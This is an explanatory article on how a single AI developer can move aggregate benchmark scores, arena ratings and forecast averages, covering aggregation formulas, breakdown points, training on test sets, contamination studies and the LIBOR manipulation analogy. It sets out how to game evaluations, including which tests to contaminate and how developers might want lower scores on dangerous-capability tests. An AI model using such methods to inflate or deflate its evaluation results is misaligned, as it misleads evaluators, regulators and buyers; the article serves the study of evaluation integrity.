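# How one developer can move combined AI benchmark scores and forecasts, and how this is detected and corrected

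## How many results become one number, and what counts as manipulating it

An aggregate is one number or ranking computed from many separate scores, votes or forecasts. Most public comparisons of artificial intelligence (AI) rely on aggregates. When a developer (a company or laboratory that builds AI models) announces that its newest model leads the field, it usually means the model's place in a ranking or a lead of a few points on an index. A formula called an aggregation rule combines results from thousands of test questions, or millions of votes, into that ranking or index.

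Combined scores are usually built from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a method for marking the answers. One benchmark covers a narrow range of skills, and it stops separating good models from better ones once they all solve most of it. Combining many benchmarks partly overcomes these limits, and the combined score reaches more people than the individual results. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) traces published scores to buyers, who cannot assess a model's abilities directly, and on to investors, regulators and the press. Each of these audiences gives a developer a reason to care about its combined score. How far one developer can move that score depends on how it is produced.

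### Suites and indices

The simplest case is the benchmark suite, a set of tests whose scores someone combines into one result. Stanford University's HELM is a well-known example. The organisers, or sometimes the developers themselves, run each model on every test, and researchers and developers use the combined result to compare models. Three formulas recur, here and in other aggregates:

- The mean is the sum of the scores divided by how many there are.
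- The median is the middle score once the scores stand in order, or the point halfway between the middle two.
- The mean win rate is the share of rival models that a model matches or beats on each test, averaged over the tests. A model that beats eight of ten rivals on one test and four of ten on another has a mean win rate of 60%, whatever the margins.

A composite index combines tests from many sources and gives each a weight. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a current example, version 5.0.1 of the company's Intelligence Index, which buyers and commentators use to compare models. Its nine tests fall into four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), each worth 25% of the index. Weights vary widely within the categories. A set of 91 office tasks makes up 15% of the index, while 657 tasks in business software make up 5%. Artificial Analysis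 runs the tests itself but accepts some settings from developers, such as a recommended temperature (which controls the randomness of a model's answers).

The last step is to take the ordinary mean of the category scores. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, gives those of the French model Mistral Large 4 as 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7. Their mean is 26.05 and their median is 25.3, while the official total is 26.0. The small mismatch between the mean and the total comes from rounding and from the fact that not every input is a percentage of right answers. On the office tasks, language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judge submissions, partly by comparing them in pairs. Artificial Analysis converts the resulting rating into a score between 0 and 1 by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, then freezes it when the model joins the index. Within that range, a difference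 of 200 rating points changes the index by 1.5 points.

The research organisation Epoch AI builds its Epoch Capabilities Index differently. It chooses no weights by hand. One statistical model covers all the scores at once, with a capability value for every AI model and a difficulty and a slope for every benchmark. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

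Software then searches for the values that best fit the recorded scores. If several models have results on the same two benchmarks and do worse on one, that one gets the higher difficulty. Epoch AI counts 41 benchmarks in the index, and a model needs results on at least four of them to appear. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because all the values are fitted together, a model's value can shift slightly when other models' results are added. The scores come from Epoch AI's own runs, independent leaderboards and developers' reports. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may have picked the scores they report to flatter their models.

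### From votes to a rating

An arena compares AI models without an answer key. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The best-known such site is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. Its text ranking of November 22 listed 427 models based on 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). Spread evenly, that would be only about 100 votes for each possible pair of models. Consumers, companies choosing a supplier and investors all consult these rankings.

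The formula behind them is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, write it in this form, where a and b stand for the strengths of models A and B:

P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

Nobody observes the strengths. Arena's software looks for the set of strengths under which the recorded votes would have been most probable, a method that statisticians call maximum likelihood, and then sorts the models by the result. To make the values readable, the site stretches them onto a scale like that of chess ratings, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. For a lead of d points the same formula becomes:

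P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), an analysis of about 1.8 million votes, counts a tie as half a win, as Arena's fit does.

In the November ranking, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon was second with 1,520. For d = 7 the formula gives 0.51, so the leader could expect to win 51 of every hundred votes between the two. The fifteenth model, at 1,493, was 34 points behind the leader and could still expect to win 45 of every hundred votes against it. A lead of 100 points, far larger than the gap between first and fifteenth place, corresponds to winning 64% of votes.

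The rule has changed over the years. According to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the site began with the Elo system from chess, which adjusts a rating after every game and so gives recent games more weight. That suits players who improve, but most models stay the same after release, and the site had a record of every vote. LMSYS, which then ran the site, therefore switched to a Bradley-Terry fit, in which the order of the votes doesn't matter. Later versions add correction terms. Because people tend to prefer longer and more heavily formatted answers, the default ranking has adjusted for such style differences since May 2025, as *RSI Arena* (2026) notes. The text rating therefore estimates how often people would prefer a model if its answers matched its rival's in style.

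### Panels and markets

Forecasts are also combined into one number. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who submit forecasts every month. The headline result is the median expert's forecast, for instance that AI will use 7% of American electricity by 2030. The organisers choose the members, and some questions are close to the members' own interests. The fourth round, covered in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, asked about AI research and technology companies' market value and hiring. The natural readers of these forecasts are people who study or make AI policy.

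Metaculus, a forecasting website, works similarly but lets anyone register and enter a probability or a range. Its Community Prediction is a median that gives newer forecasts more weight. When the forecasts are sorted by value, half the total weight lies on either side of this median. Metaculus also scores forecasters once a question resolves, so a careless or dishonest forecast somewhat hurts its author's reputation.

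In a prediction market such as Kalshi or Polymarket, people buy and sell shares in an outcome for real money, and the share price is the aggregate, with no set formula. A typical share pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 62 cents corresponds to a probability of roughly 62%. Traders who think the price is too low buy shares, which pushes it up. An opinion has more weight when its holder puts more money behind it, whereas a median counts each forecaster equally. Traders, journalists and other forecasters all read the price. Every contract also names a resolution source, the page or body whose published result decides who gets paid. For some AI contracts, that source is an arena ranking.

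### Influence, error and manipulation

A developer can raise its place in any of these aggregates by building a better model. The aggregates are meant to record this kind of influence, even when the developer chose its priorities with a benchmark in mind, as long as the ability is real and carries over to other work.

A score can also move because of an error or an undisclosed difference in method. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists several corrections. Until September 30, one of the site's measures for AI agents, "steerability", counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit. In August, the site changed the ratings of two image models to reflect the models' native service rather than an outside host's. In July, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards from votes cast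 on or after July 1, without giving a reason in the entry. None of this implies that a developer did anything improper, but someone who saw only the ratings would have seen models rise and fall when the models themselves had not changed.

Manipulation is an action intended to move an aggregate without a matching change in what the aggregate should measure. Training on a leaked answer key in order to score well is manipulation. If a developer collects the same answer key by accident while scraping the public web, the score is equally wrong, but this is contamination without manipulation because the developer didn't intend to change the score.

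Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, put this into a simple equation:

score = true quality + systematic bias + random noise / validity of the benchmark

Noise grows as a benchmark wears out and its validity falls. The bias term combines contamination, leaks, deliberate optimisation and quirks of the test's format, which makes it hard to identify a culprit. If a model scores 80 on a public mathematics test and 70 on new questions of equal difficulty, the ten-point gap is good evidence of bias, but it gives hardly any information about which of these causes produced it, and even less about what anyone at the company intended.

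A gap like that can open even when nobody plans it. Dave and colleagues simulated a market with six developers, an evaluator, a regulator, investors and 51 groups of customers. Each developer learned from experience which investments raised its scores, and none had a strategy of deception. Published scores still diverged from customer satisfaction whenever the benchmarks rewarded a different mix of skills from the one customers needed and benchmark-focused spending raised scores faster than other spending. They offer the model as a source of hypotheses and don't claim that real companies behave this way, but it shows that inflated scores alone cannot prove bad faith.

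A site's rules do not settle the matter either. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* expressly allows developers to test several unreleased variants under anonymous labels. One company may do this to find out which version people like, and another in the hope that one variant scores well by luck, but their submissions would look much the same. Evidence of intent has to come from other sources, such as internal messages, training records or public remarks. Mark Zuckerberg made one such remark, quoted in Willison (2025), when he said that the version of Llama 4 Meta released had none of the tuning for the arena.

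### What a developer stands to gain

For capability scores the ordinary motive is plain enough: a higher rank brings customers and capital. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, express it as a payoff that each developer tries to make as large as possible:

payoff = average chance of beating a rival, over all rivals and weighted categories − cost of investment

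They do not assume that companies optimise one public leaderboard, but the formula has consequences that also apply to real leaderboards. Only differences between models count, so a developer also gains when a competitor's score falls, though only in the comparison with that competitor. A given improvement helps most against models with similar scores. On Arena's scale, ten extra points add about 1.4 percentage points to the chance of beating a model of the same rating, and about 0.5 against one 400 points away. Fifteen models at the top of the text ranking are within 34 points of each other, so small gains matter there. Raman and colleagues examined data from Arena and from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. They found that the top group became more crowded over time and that developers improved most in the categories where they lagged.

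Hays and colleagues assume that a developer values winning any of several leaderboards, not just the overall one. Examples are leaderboards for open-weight models (those anyone can download) or for models below a certain price. This explains why companies enter models that are plainly weaker than their own best, as OpenAI did in 2025 with its open-weight models. It also means that developers can have reason to manipulate an aggregate score even for models far below the top of the overall ranking.

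Developers usually want high scores, but they prefer low ones on tests of dangerous capabilities. Dave and colleagues point out that leading developers have tied release decisions to their own capability thresholds, and that the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them. A high score for hacking or weapons knowledge may therefore lead to delay, expensive safeguards or an unwelcome inquiry.

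These preferences can reverse. A company near a regulatory threshold could benefit from looking less capable than it is. One that wants to impress investors, or favours rules that would burden smaller competitors more, might not mind its model looking dangerous. A high score on Epoch AI's separate cybersecurity index can appeal to companies that want their software defended and also worry governments. The direction of an error is therefore unreliable evidence of who wanted it.

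A developer's means of moving an aggregate are easier to list than its motives. In the table below, "direct" means that a developer can affect the aggregate without first moving another one. "Indirect" means that forecasters or traders respond to scores the developer has already moved. A contract that settles on a ranking is a special case, because any method that affects the ranking can also affect the contract.

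| Route of influence | Benchmark suite | Composite index | Arena ranking | Expert panel | Prediction market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training for the tests or for voters' tastes | Direct | Direct | Direct | Indirect | Indirect |
| Choosing which versions or results to publish | Direct | Direct | Direct | Indirect | Indirect |
| Steering votes and prompts | None | Only if the index includes votes | Direct | Indirect | Indirect |
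| Controlling funding, access, settings or scoring software | Direct | Direct | Partial | Indirect | Indirect |
| Disclosing or withholding information | Where developers report scores | Where developers report scores | Slight | Direct | Direct |
| Entering forecasts or trades | None | None | None | Direct, if staff take part | Direct |

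## How far one actor can move each kind of average

A dishonest forecast and a score inflated by training both make one input to an aggregate wrong. How far the aggregate then moves depends on the aggregation rule, and anyone who has the inputs can calculate this in advance.

Statisticians use the breakdown point to describe how well an average resists manipulation. It is the smallest share of the inputs that someone must corrupt to move the result as far as they like. The mean has the lowest possible breakdown point, because corrupting one input is always enough. Moving the mean of ten inputs by one unit requires changing one input by ten units, and with a thousand inputs it requires a change of a thousand units. A trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest inputs and averages the rest. If it discards a quarter at each end, someone must corrupt more than a quarter of the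 inputs to move the result without limit. The median discards everything except the middle, and its breakdown point is one half. No reasonable average does better, because once false inputs outnumber true ones, no one can tell from the numbers alone which group is which.

Test scores and probabilities have limits, so nobody can move an average of them indefinitely. On a 100-point scale, one score out of ten can move the mean by at most ten points, and one out of fifty by at most two. But a developer who trails by half a point only needs to move the average a little, and the breakdown point is a poor measure of how easy that is.

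### Ten forecasters and one outlier

If nine members of a panel of ten forecast 10% and the tenth, who wants a high number, forecasts 99%, the mean is 18.9%. The median stays at 10%, and so does a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest forecasts.

Some people who combine forecasts prefer a different rule, the geometric mean of odds. The odds are the probability of the event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 10% becomes 1/9 and 99% becomes 99. The rule multiplies the odds together, takes the root and converts the result back into a probability:

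pooled odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × odds₁₀)^(1/10)

Nine forecasts at odds of 1/9 and one at odds of 99 give pooled odds of 0.219, or about 18%. That is close to the mean, but the two are no longer close when the tenth forecast becomes more extreme.

| Tenth forecast | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.0% | 10% | 10% | 10.0% |
| 99% | 18.9% | 10% | 10% | 18.0% |
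| 99.99% | 19.0% | 10% | 10% | 25.8% |
| 0.01% | 9.0% | 10% | 10% | 5.2% |

Raising one forecast from 99% to 99.99% hardly changes the mean, which can never exceed 19% here, but it multiplies that forecast's odds by about 100 and the pooled odds by about 1.6. A forecast of exactly 100% has infinite odds and moves the pool to 100% whatever the other nine believe, so one member can break this rule in a panel of any size. The rule is attractive because a forecaster with overwhelming evidence perhaps deserves that much influence, but a forecaster without such evidence can type extra nines just as easily. An organiser who likes the rule can limit the damage by restricting every forecast to between, say, 1% and 99%.

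The bottom row matters for forecasts of rare disasters. A developer who wants a risk to look small can lower the mean by only one percentage point, because 10% is already close to zero. If the forecasts are combined using the geometric mean of odds, the developer can cut the estimate almost in half.

The median doesn't move in this example because nine people agree exactly, which doesn't happen on real panels. Suppose instead that the forecasts are 2%, 4%, 6% and so on up to 20%, so the mean and the median are both 11%. If the member at 2% switches to 99%, the mean rises to 20.7% and the median to 13%, because the middle of the list shifts by one place. If the member at 20% makes the same switch, the median stays at 11%. A false forecast affects the median only when it crosses the middle, and then moves it only as far as the next forecast. On the panel of 339 AI experts described earlier,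 the median is the 170th forecast in order, and one member who crosses the middle can shift it to the 171st. Metaculus gives newer forecasts more weight, so a new forecast there can move the median past more than one older forecast.

A single developer may have several employees on one panel, and together they can move the averages further than one could alone. If two members of the original panel forecast 99%, the mean rises to 27.8% and the trimmed mean to 21.1%, because trimming removes only one of their forecasts. If five members do so, the median rises to 54.5%, halfway between the two groups' forecasts.

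### Bribing a test

A developer can't set its model's benchmark score directly, but it can train the model on the test. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) treat this as election fraud. The models are candidates, and each test in a suite is a voter that ranks them by score. Training on a test is equivalent to bribing that voter to move the developer's model up its ranking while keeping the other models in the same order. A suite's robustness for a given model is the smallest number of tests the developer must train on for that model to finish first or tie for first.

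For the mean, the rule takes two lines to derive. Raising one score by some number of points raises the mean of m tests by that number divided by m. To close a deficit, meaning the distance between the model's mean and the leader's, the developer therefore needs

sum of the gains on the chosen tests ≥ m × deficit

and it gets there soonest by taking the tests with the largest possible gains first. Suppose a suite has ten tests, the model is 4 points behind, and the three largest possible gains are 25, 20 and 10 points. The developer needs 10 × 4 = 40 points in total. One test gives 25, which is too few. Two give 45, so two tests suffice, and the model finishes half a point ahead with its other eight scores unchanged. In a weighted index each gain counts in proportion to the test's weight, so the developer would start where weight times possible gain is largest.

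Under the median, the size of a gain hardly matters. To match the best median among its rivals, a developer needs its model to reach that level on half the tests. It can count the tests where the model already does and raise only as many other scores as it needs. If the best rival median is 65, raising a score from 20 to 60 doesn't help, while raising one from 64 to 65 helps as much as raising it to 100.

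Pairwise majority compares models two at a time. One model is at least as good as another if it matches or beats that model on at least half the tests, and it can finish first only if it does so against every rival. Mean win rate also ignores the size of the margins, but it counts every rival on every test.

In an invented suite of ten tests and 101 models, the leader scores 68 on every test and beats 98 of its 100 rivals each time. The developer's model scores 50 on every test and beats 50 rivals each time. Training on any one test would raise its score on that test to 100.

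- Under the mean, four tests are enough, because each adds 50 points and the total deficit is 180.
- Under the median or pairwise majority, the developer needs five.
- Under mean win rate, it needs all ten.

The last result arises because a ranking gives no extra credit for winning by a wide margin. Under the mean, a score of 100 against the leader's 68 gives the developer's model 32 points to offset losses on other tests. In a ranking, the model beats 100 rivals on a test it was trained on and the leader still beats 97, so the model gains only three places on the leader, while it loses 48 on every test it wasn't trained on.

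### Results on two real suites

Gordienko and colleagues calculated these numbers from two public sets of scores. The first is HELM's results for 22 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with each subject treated as a separate test. The second comes from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and contains scores for 4,507 models on the 24 reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. They treated each model in turn as the one its developer wants to promote, and the table gives the result for the median model.

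| Aggregation rule | MMLU: subjects needed, of 57 | BIG-Bench Hard: tasks needed, of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

A typical model is far from first place, though, and its developer has little reason to try. The figures for strong models are more worrying. Among the quarter of models with the highest mean scores, the typical number of MMLU subjects a model had to train on to finish first was 6.5 under the mean, 9.5 under the median, 18 under pairwise majority and 21 under mean win rate. With training on five subjects or fewer, three of the 22 models could finish first under the mean, including one that was already first. Under mean win rate, only the existing leader could. The models are few and come from a few developers, so the exact shares are unreliable,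 but the order of the rules from easiest to hardest to manipulate is clear.

On BIG-Bench Hard the median was no harder to move than the mean, which is surprising for a rule with a breakdown point of one half. To move the median, a developer never has to raise more than half the scores past the best rival's median, here 12 of 24. The typical entry reached that median on none of the tasks, so it needed the full 12. The mean has no such limit, and most of these entries were so far behind that perfect scores on 12 tasks still left them short of the total they needed. The results by model size fit this explanation. For models with up to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the mean required 16 tasks and the median 12, while for those above 40 billion both required eight. In the strongest quarter the median was again slightly harder to move, requiring ten tasks compared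 with nine for the mean.

All these counts rest on assumptions that favour the developer. They assume that training raises a chosen score to 100%, takes the same effort however far the score rises, and never harms the model elsewhere, and that rivals' scores don't change. In practice, as Gordienko and colleagues acknowledge, leaked answers may help only partly and may make a model worse at other things, so a real developer would often need more tests than the table shows.

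The calculation may overstate the difficulty for two reasons. First, it assumes that training on one test doesn't raise scores on others, but practice on high-school physics questions could easily help with college physics. Second, the number of tests is an unreliable measure of effort when the tests are distributed together. MMLU's 57 subjects come as one public dataset, so a developer willing to train on 16 of them would have little more trouble training on 45. Needing to train on more tests is a real obstacle only when different people hold the tests, or when broader training makes the developer easier to catch.

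The paper's hardness result offers even less protection. Gordienko and colleagues prove that finding the set of tests that takes the least effort to train on is NP-hard under mean win rate. Roughly, this means that no known algorithm solves every case quickly as the number of tests and models grows. But the result concerns the worst case, and real suites are small. A laptop computed the exact answers for all the models in both tables, and the whole analysis took about two hours. If every test takes the same effort, a fast method also finds a set no larger than one and a half times the minimum plus one, so where ten tests would be enough, a developer can quickly find a set of 16 or fewer. The developer can also skip the search and train on every test. Under the mean, when every test takes the same effort, sorting the tests by gain is enough to find the smallest set.

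### The price of mean win rate

Mean win rate did better on both suites, but unlike the mean, it makes a model's result depend on which other models are in the table. In the made-up example below, models A and B are tied until someone adds model C.

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Mean score | Mean win rate without C | Mean win rate with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 70 | 50% | 50% |
| B | 70 | 62 | 66 | 50% | 75% |
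| C | 50 | 61 | 55.5 | – | 25% |

Neither A nor B has changed, and C is worse than both on average. But C scores between them on the second test, which gives B another win and A another loss. B's developer could therefore benefit from entering C even if C had no chance of doing well.

HELM dropped mean win rate in 2025 partly for this reason. It had adopted the rule because its tests used different metrics, and averaging numbers on different scales makes little sense. For the newer *HELM Capabilities* suite, Xu, Mai and Liang (2025) instead converted every score to a scale from 0 to 1 and ranked models by their mean score. They made the change because mean win rate depends on which models are included, and because small variations in a score can reverse ranks. The second problem is serious when many models have similar scores. If ten models are within half a point of one another, half a point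 of luck can move the lowest one past all the others, and its win rate on that test jumps although its ability has barely changed.

The first HELM Capabilities ranking also shows that a high score on one test can decide which model has the highest mean. Gemini 2.0 Flash led with 0.679, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 0.674, mainly because of its high score on Omni-MATH, a test of olympiad mathematics. Other models led on the remaining four tests. A gap of 0.005 in the mean of five tests is 0.025 in total, so an extra 2.5 percentage points on any one test would have put Claude level.

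Which rule is safer depends on what the organiser controls. Mean win rate gives a lot of protection when the organiser decides which models enter and compares them on many separately held tests. When developers can enter as many models as they like, the mean at least prevents one entry from changing the scores of others. The choice no longer matters much for HELM, which went into maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

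Pairwise majority avoids the problem for any given pair, because C's scores don't affect the comparison between A and B. But it can produce a cycle, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A. In both suites that Gordienko and colleagues examined, one model beat every other, so there was no cycle at the top.

### What no voting rule can do

A better formula cannot remove manipulation altogether. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved this for rules that pick a winner from voters' rankings. If at least three candidates can win and no single voter decides the outcome alone, then in some situations a voter can get a better result by misreporting their preferences. The same limit applies when the candidates are AI models.

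The theorem doesn't show how difficult manipulation is, as Gordienko and colleagues point out. Situations where manipulation is possible may be rare, or a voter may need to know everyone else's ballot to recognise one. The theorem is also about voters who misreport their own preferences, and tests have no preferences. In a benchmark suite, an outsider does the bribing, so the theorem serves as a warning by analogy.

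It also doesn't cover every way of combining numbers. Suppose each member of a panel wants the published figure to be as close as possible to their own honest estimate. If the figure is the median, nobody gains by lying. Someone whose estimate is below the median would like to pull it down, but lowering their forecast changes nothing, because it is already on the low side. They could move the median only by raising their forecast above it, which would push the median up. The argument fails if a member wants the figure to be high or low for its own sake, as a number of banks did and as a developer with something to sell may.

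### How one bank could move LIBOR

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was an interest rate based on banks' own estimates. Each working day, every bank on a panel submitted the rate at which it believed it could borrow from other banks. The organisers dropped roughly the highest quarter and the lowest quarter of the submissions and published the mean of the rest. HM Treasury's *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR* (2012) estimated that contracts worth at least $300 trillion referred to LIBOR.

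A single bank could still move the trimmed average, though many people thought the trimming prevented this. *Are Interest Rate Fixings Fixed?* (Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam, 2012) demonstrates this with the real submissions for the three-month Australian dollar rate on June 29, 2012. Seven banks took part, so the rule dropped one submission at each end. The second row of the table shows what would have happened if the lowest bank had submitted the same rate as the highest. The table adds the mean and the median for comparison.

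| | Submissions in order (%) | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 3.90, 3.99, 4.00 (twice), 4.01, 4.02, 4.03 | 3.993 | 4.004 | 4.00 |
| Lowest bank switches to 4.03 | 3.99, 4.00 (twice), 4.01, 4.02, 4.03 (twice) | 4.011 | 4.012 | 4.01 |

The trimming still removes one submission of 4.03 from the top, but the other 4.03 now enters the average. Because the bank is no longer at the bottom of the list, the trimming there now removes 3.99, which used to count. The published rate rises by 0.8 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), even if the false submission is the one removed. The trimming did limit the damage, since the plain mean would have risen by about 1.9 basis points. The median would have risen by one basis point, slightly more than the trimmed mean, because the next submission happened to be that far away.

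Eisl and colleagues repeated this exercise for the trading days from January 2005 to June 2012. On average, one bank could move the Australian dollar rate (seven or eight contributing banks) by 1.13 basis points, the US dollar rate (16 to 18 banks) by 0.45, and Euribor, a similar euro rate (about 40 banks), by 0.17. Three banks together could move the three rates by 3.47, 1.50 and 0.54 basis points, respectively. Moves this small can still be worth a lot to a bank. In September 2008, Deutsche Bank calculated that it stood to gain or lose €68 million for each basis point.

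The size of the panel mattered at least as much as the averaging formula. The median would have cut a single bank's influence by about a third on average compared with the trimmed mean, and by half for Euribor. In the small Australian panel, however, the order reversed when three banks colluded, with the median moving furthest and the plain mean least. If three of the low-submitting banks on June 29 had switched to 4.03, the median would have risen to 4.03. Three out of seven is below the median's breakdown point, and the result stayed within the range of the honest submissions, but the shift could still have cost counterparties money.

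These were calculations of what banks could have done, but regulators established from other evidence that some had tried. The FSA, then Britain's financial regulator, fined Barclays over submissions it made at the request of its own derivatives traders and others it kept low to avoid bad press. Barclays therefore had reasons to push the same number in different directions.

The Wheatley Review recommended in 2012 that the authorities keep LIBOR and make banks support their submissions with records of real transactions. This fix didn't last, because too few of those transactions took place. The final LIBOR rates appeared on September 30, 2024, and the Bank of England's *The end of LIBOR* (2024) names SONIA for sterling and SOFR for dollars as robust replacements. Both are calculated from actual overnight transactions, weighted by size, so a bank that wants to move them has to trade at a bad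 price rather than misstate its borrowing costs. The nearest equivalent in AI is an organiser who runs the tests instead of publishing the developer's own figures.

SONIA is a trimmed mean, the mean of the central half of transactions by volume, according to the Bank of England's *SONIA key features and policies*. The New York Fed's *Secured Overnight Financing Rate Data* describes SOFR as a median. The Bank of England first proposed a median for SONIA too, before choosing the trimmed mean. Its paper *The reform of SONIA* (2017) reports a test that added an imaginary £1 billion trade to each day's data, three basis points above or below the median. The median moved by a basis point or more on just under 10% of days, and the trimmed mean never moved that much. Lenders tend to deal in whole basis points, so transactions cluster at those rates, and a small change near the middle of the data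 can move the median from one cluster to the next. The median can withstand more false data than the trimmed mean before it breaks down completely, but on those days the added trade moved the median more.

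## Training a model for the benchmarks that count

The calculations for MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard assumed that a developer who trains on a test gets full marks on it and loses nothing elsewhere. Several research groups have tested this by contaminating models on purpose, and found that the effect depends heavily on how closely the training material matches the test.

### Training on the test questions

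The most direct method is to put the test's questions and answers into the training data. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) added as many as 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems, to small models' pretraining data, the large collection of text from which a language model first learns. With ten copies or fewer, the models did about as badly as models trained without the test. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to near the maximum. The models had learned no mathematics, however, and their scores fell back to roughly zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers.

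The largest of these models had only 344 million parameters, so the threshold of 100 copies may not apply to commercial models. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, but adding fresh text reduced the gain, and developers train commercial models on a great deal of it.

*Gaperon* (2025) describes a similar experiment on larger models. The developers of a family of French-English models mixed benchmark test questions into the last phase of training. The largest model, with 24 billion parameters, averaged 81.1 over nine tests, compared with 65.9 for the clean version and 79.3 for OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion parameters. No single score reached 100% (MMLU, for instance, rose from 52% to 80%), so the assumption of full marks overestimated the developer's gain. But a 15-point gain in the average is still far larger than the gap between most leading models.

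The damage elsewhere was modest. In the 8-billion-parameter version, an AI judge marked coherence, style and originality about half a point lower on a five-point scale as the share of test questions in the final mix rose to 50%, while grammar hardly changed. On four benchmarks that the developers hadn't leaked into the training data, the contaminated versions did about as well as the clean one or better. On one, the health-care test CareQA, the score rose from 39% to as much as 56%, so a new test won't always expose a contaminated model. When test questions made up more than 75% of the mix, however, the model simply memorised them, and a slight change in the format of the prompt ruined its score.

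### Reworded and translated copies

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, studied training examples that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. They took Olmo 3, whose training data is public, and fine-tuned it (gave it a shorter round of extra training) on reworded copies of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test. Accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, about as much as with exact copies. Accuracy on a related test stayed at about 28%. This is only weak evidence that the model had learned something narrow, because random guessing gets about 24% on that test, and it may have been too hard to show an improvement.

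Two other benchmarks gave different results. Training on reworded copies of half the questions in MBPP, a set of short programming problems, raised accuracy on the other half by 7 points and on a separate programming test by 12, so some of the gain extended beyond the benchmark. Training on reworded copies of puzzles from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, hardly helped, and one way of rewriting them lowered accuracy by more than 8 points.

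The MuSR result differs from the experiment with MATH, where nothing carried over to changed questions, probably because of how the models were trained. Spiesberger and colleagues started with a much more capable model and trained it on worked solutions by an even stronger one, from which it could learn how to solve that type of puzzle.

Copies like these also get into training data by accident. Olmo 3's data contained reworded versions of every MBPP problem and of at least 76% of a set of competition programming problems, although its developers had filtered out copies. Such filters mostly check for shared strings of words, and none that the researchers tried removed more than 6.5% of the reworded copies. A translated question shares even fewer strings with the original, so these filters would probably miss it too. Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether accidental amounts matter by adding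 reworded MuSR questions to ordinary training data at about the rate they had estimated for Olmo 3. Three models then scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than the same models after clean training, although for one model, part of the gap arose because the clean version got worse.

### Training on material that resembles the test

Developers mostly prepare models for benchmarks indirectly. A developer who expects a mathematics test can collect more mathematical training data, write practice questions in the same format, or train the model to lay out its answers the way the scoring software requires. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task" and don't consider it malpractice.

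*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a large-scale method for selecting training documents that resemble benchmark questions. Software converts the questions and a sample of documents into lists of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers, and scores each document by how closely it matches the questions. A second program, which needs less computing power, learns to predict these scores and does so for billions of other documents. The developer then trains the model on the documents that score highest.

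Training a model for particular benchmarks is hard to call cheating. Machine learning benchmarks used to come with a training set that every entrant used, but language model benchmarks often supply only the test questions and leave preparation to each developer. A company whose customers need help with mathematics has good reason to teach its model mathematics, and it can do so without using any test answers. When a benchmark publishes practice questions, developers are arguably meant to use them.

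Even innocent preparation distorts comparisons if some developers do more of it than others. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) compared a mathematics model with several versions that other groups had fine-tuned to reason better. The published scores of these versions were 27 points higher on average than the original's. After Wang and Heckel trained all the models, including the original, in the same way on the test's questions without the answers, the difference almost disappeared. One version, which had learned from the output of a stronger model, kept its lead, so not all the reported progress came from familiarity with the task.

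### A race that never settles

If every developer prepared equally, the ranking might still be right. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, use game theory to ask whether competition leads to that outcome. In their game the organiser of the benchmark moves first and announces how much training it will give every model before the test. On an ordinary benchmark the amount is zero. The developers know the quality of one another's models, which the organiser doesn't. They all choose at the same time how much benchmark-specific training to add, and each receives

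payoff = reward for its rank − cost of its benchmark-specific training

The organiser wants the ranking to match the models' underlying quality and wants to spend as little as possible on training them.

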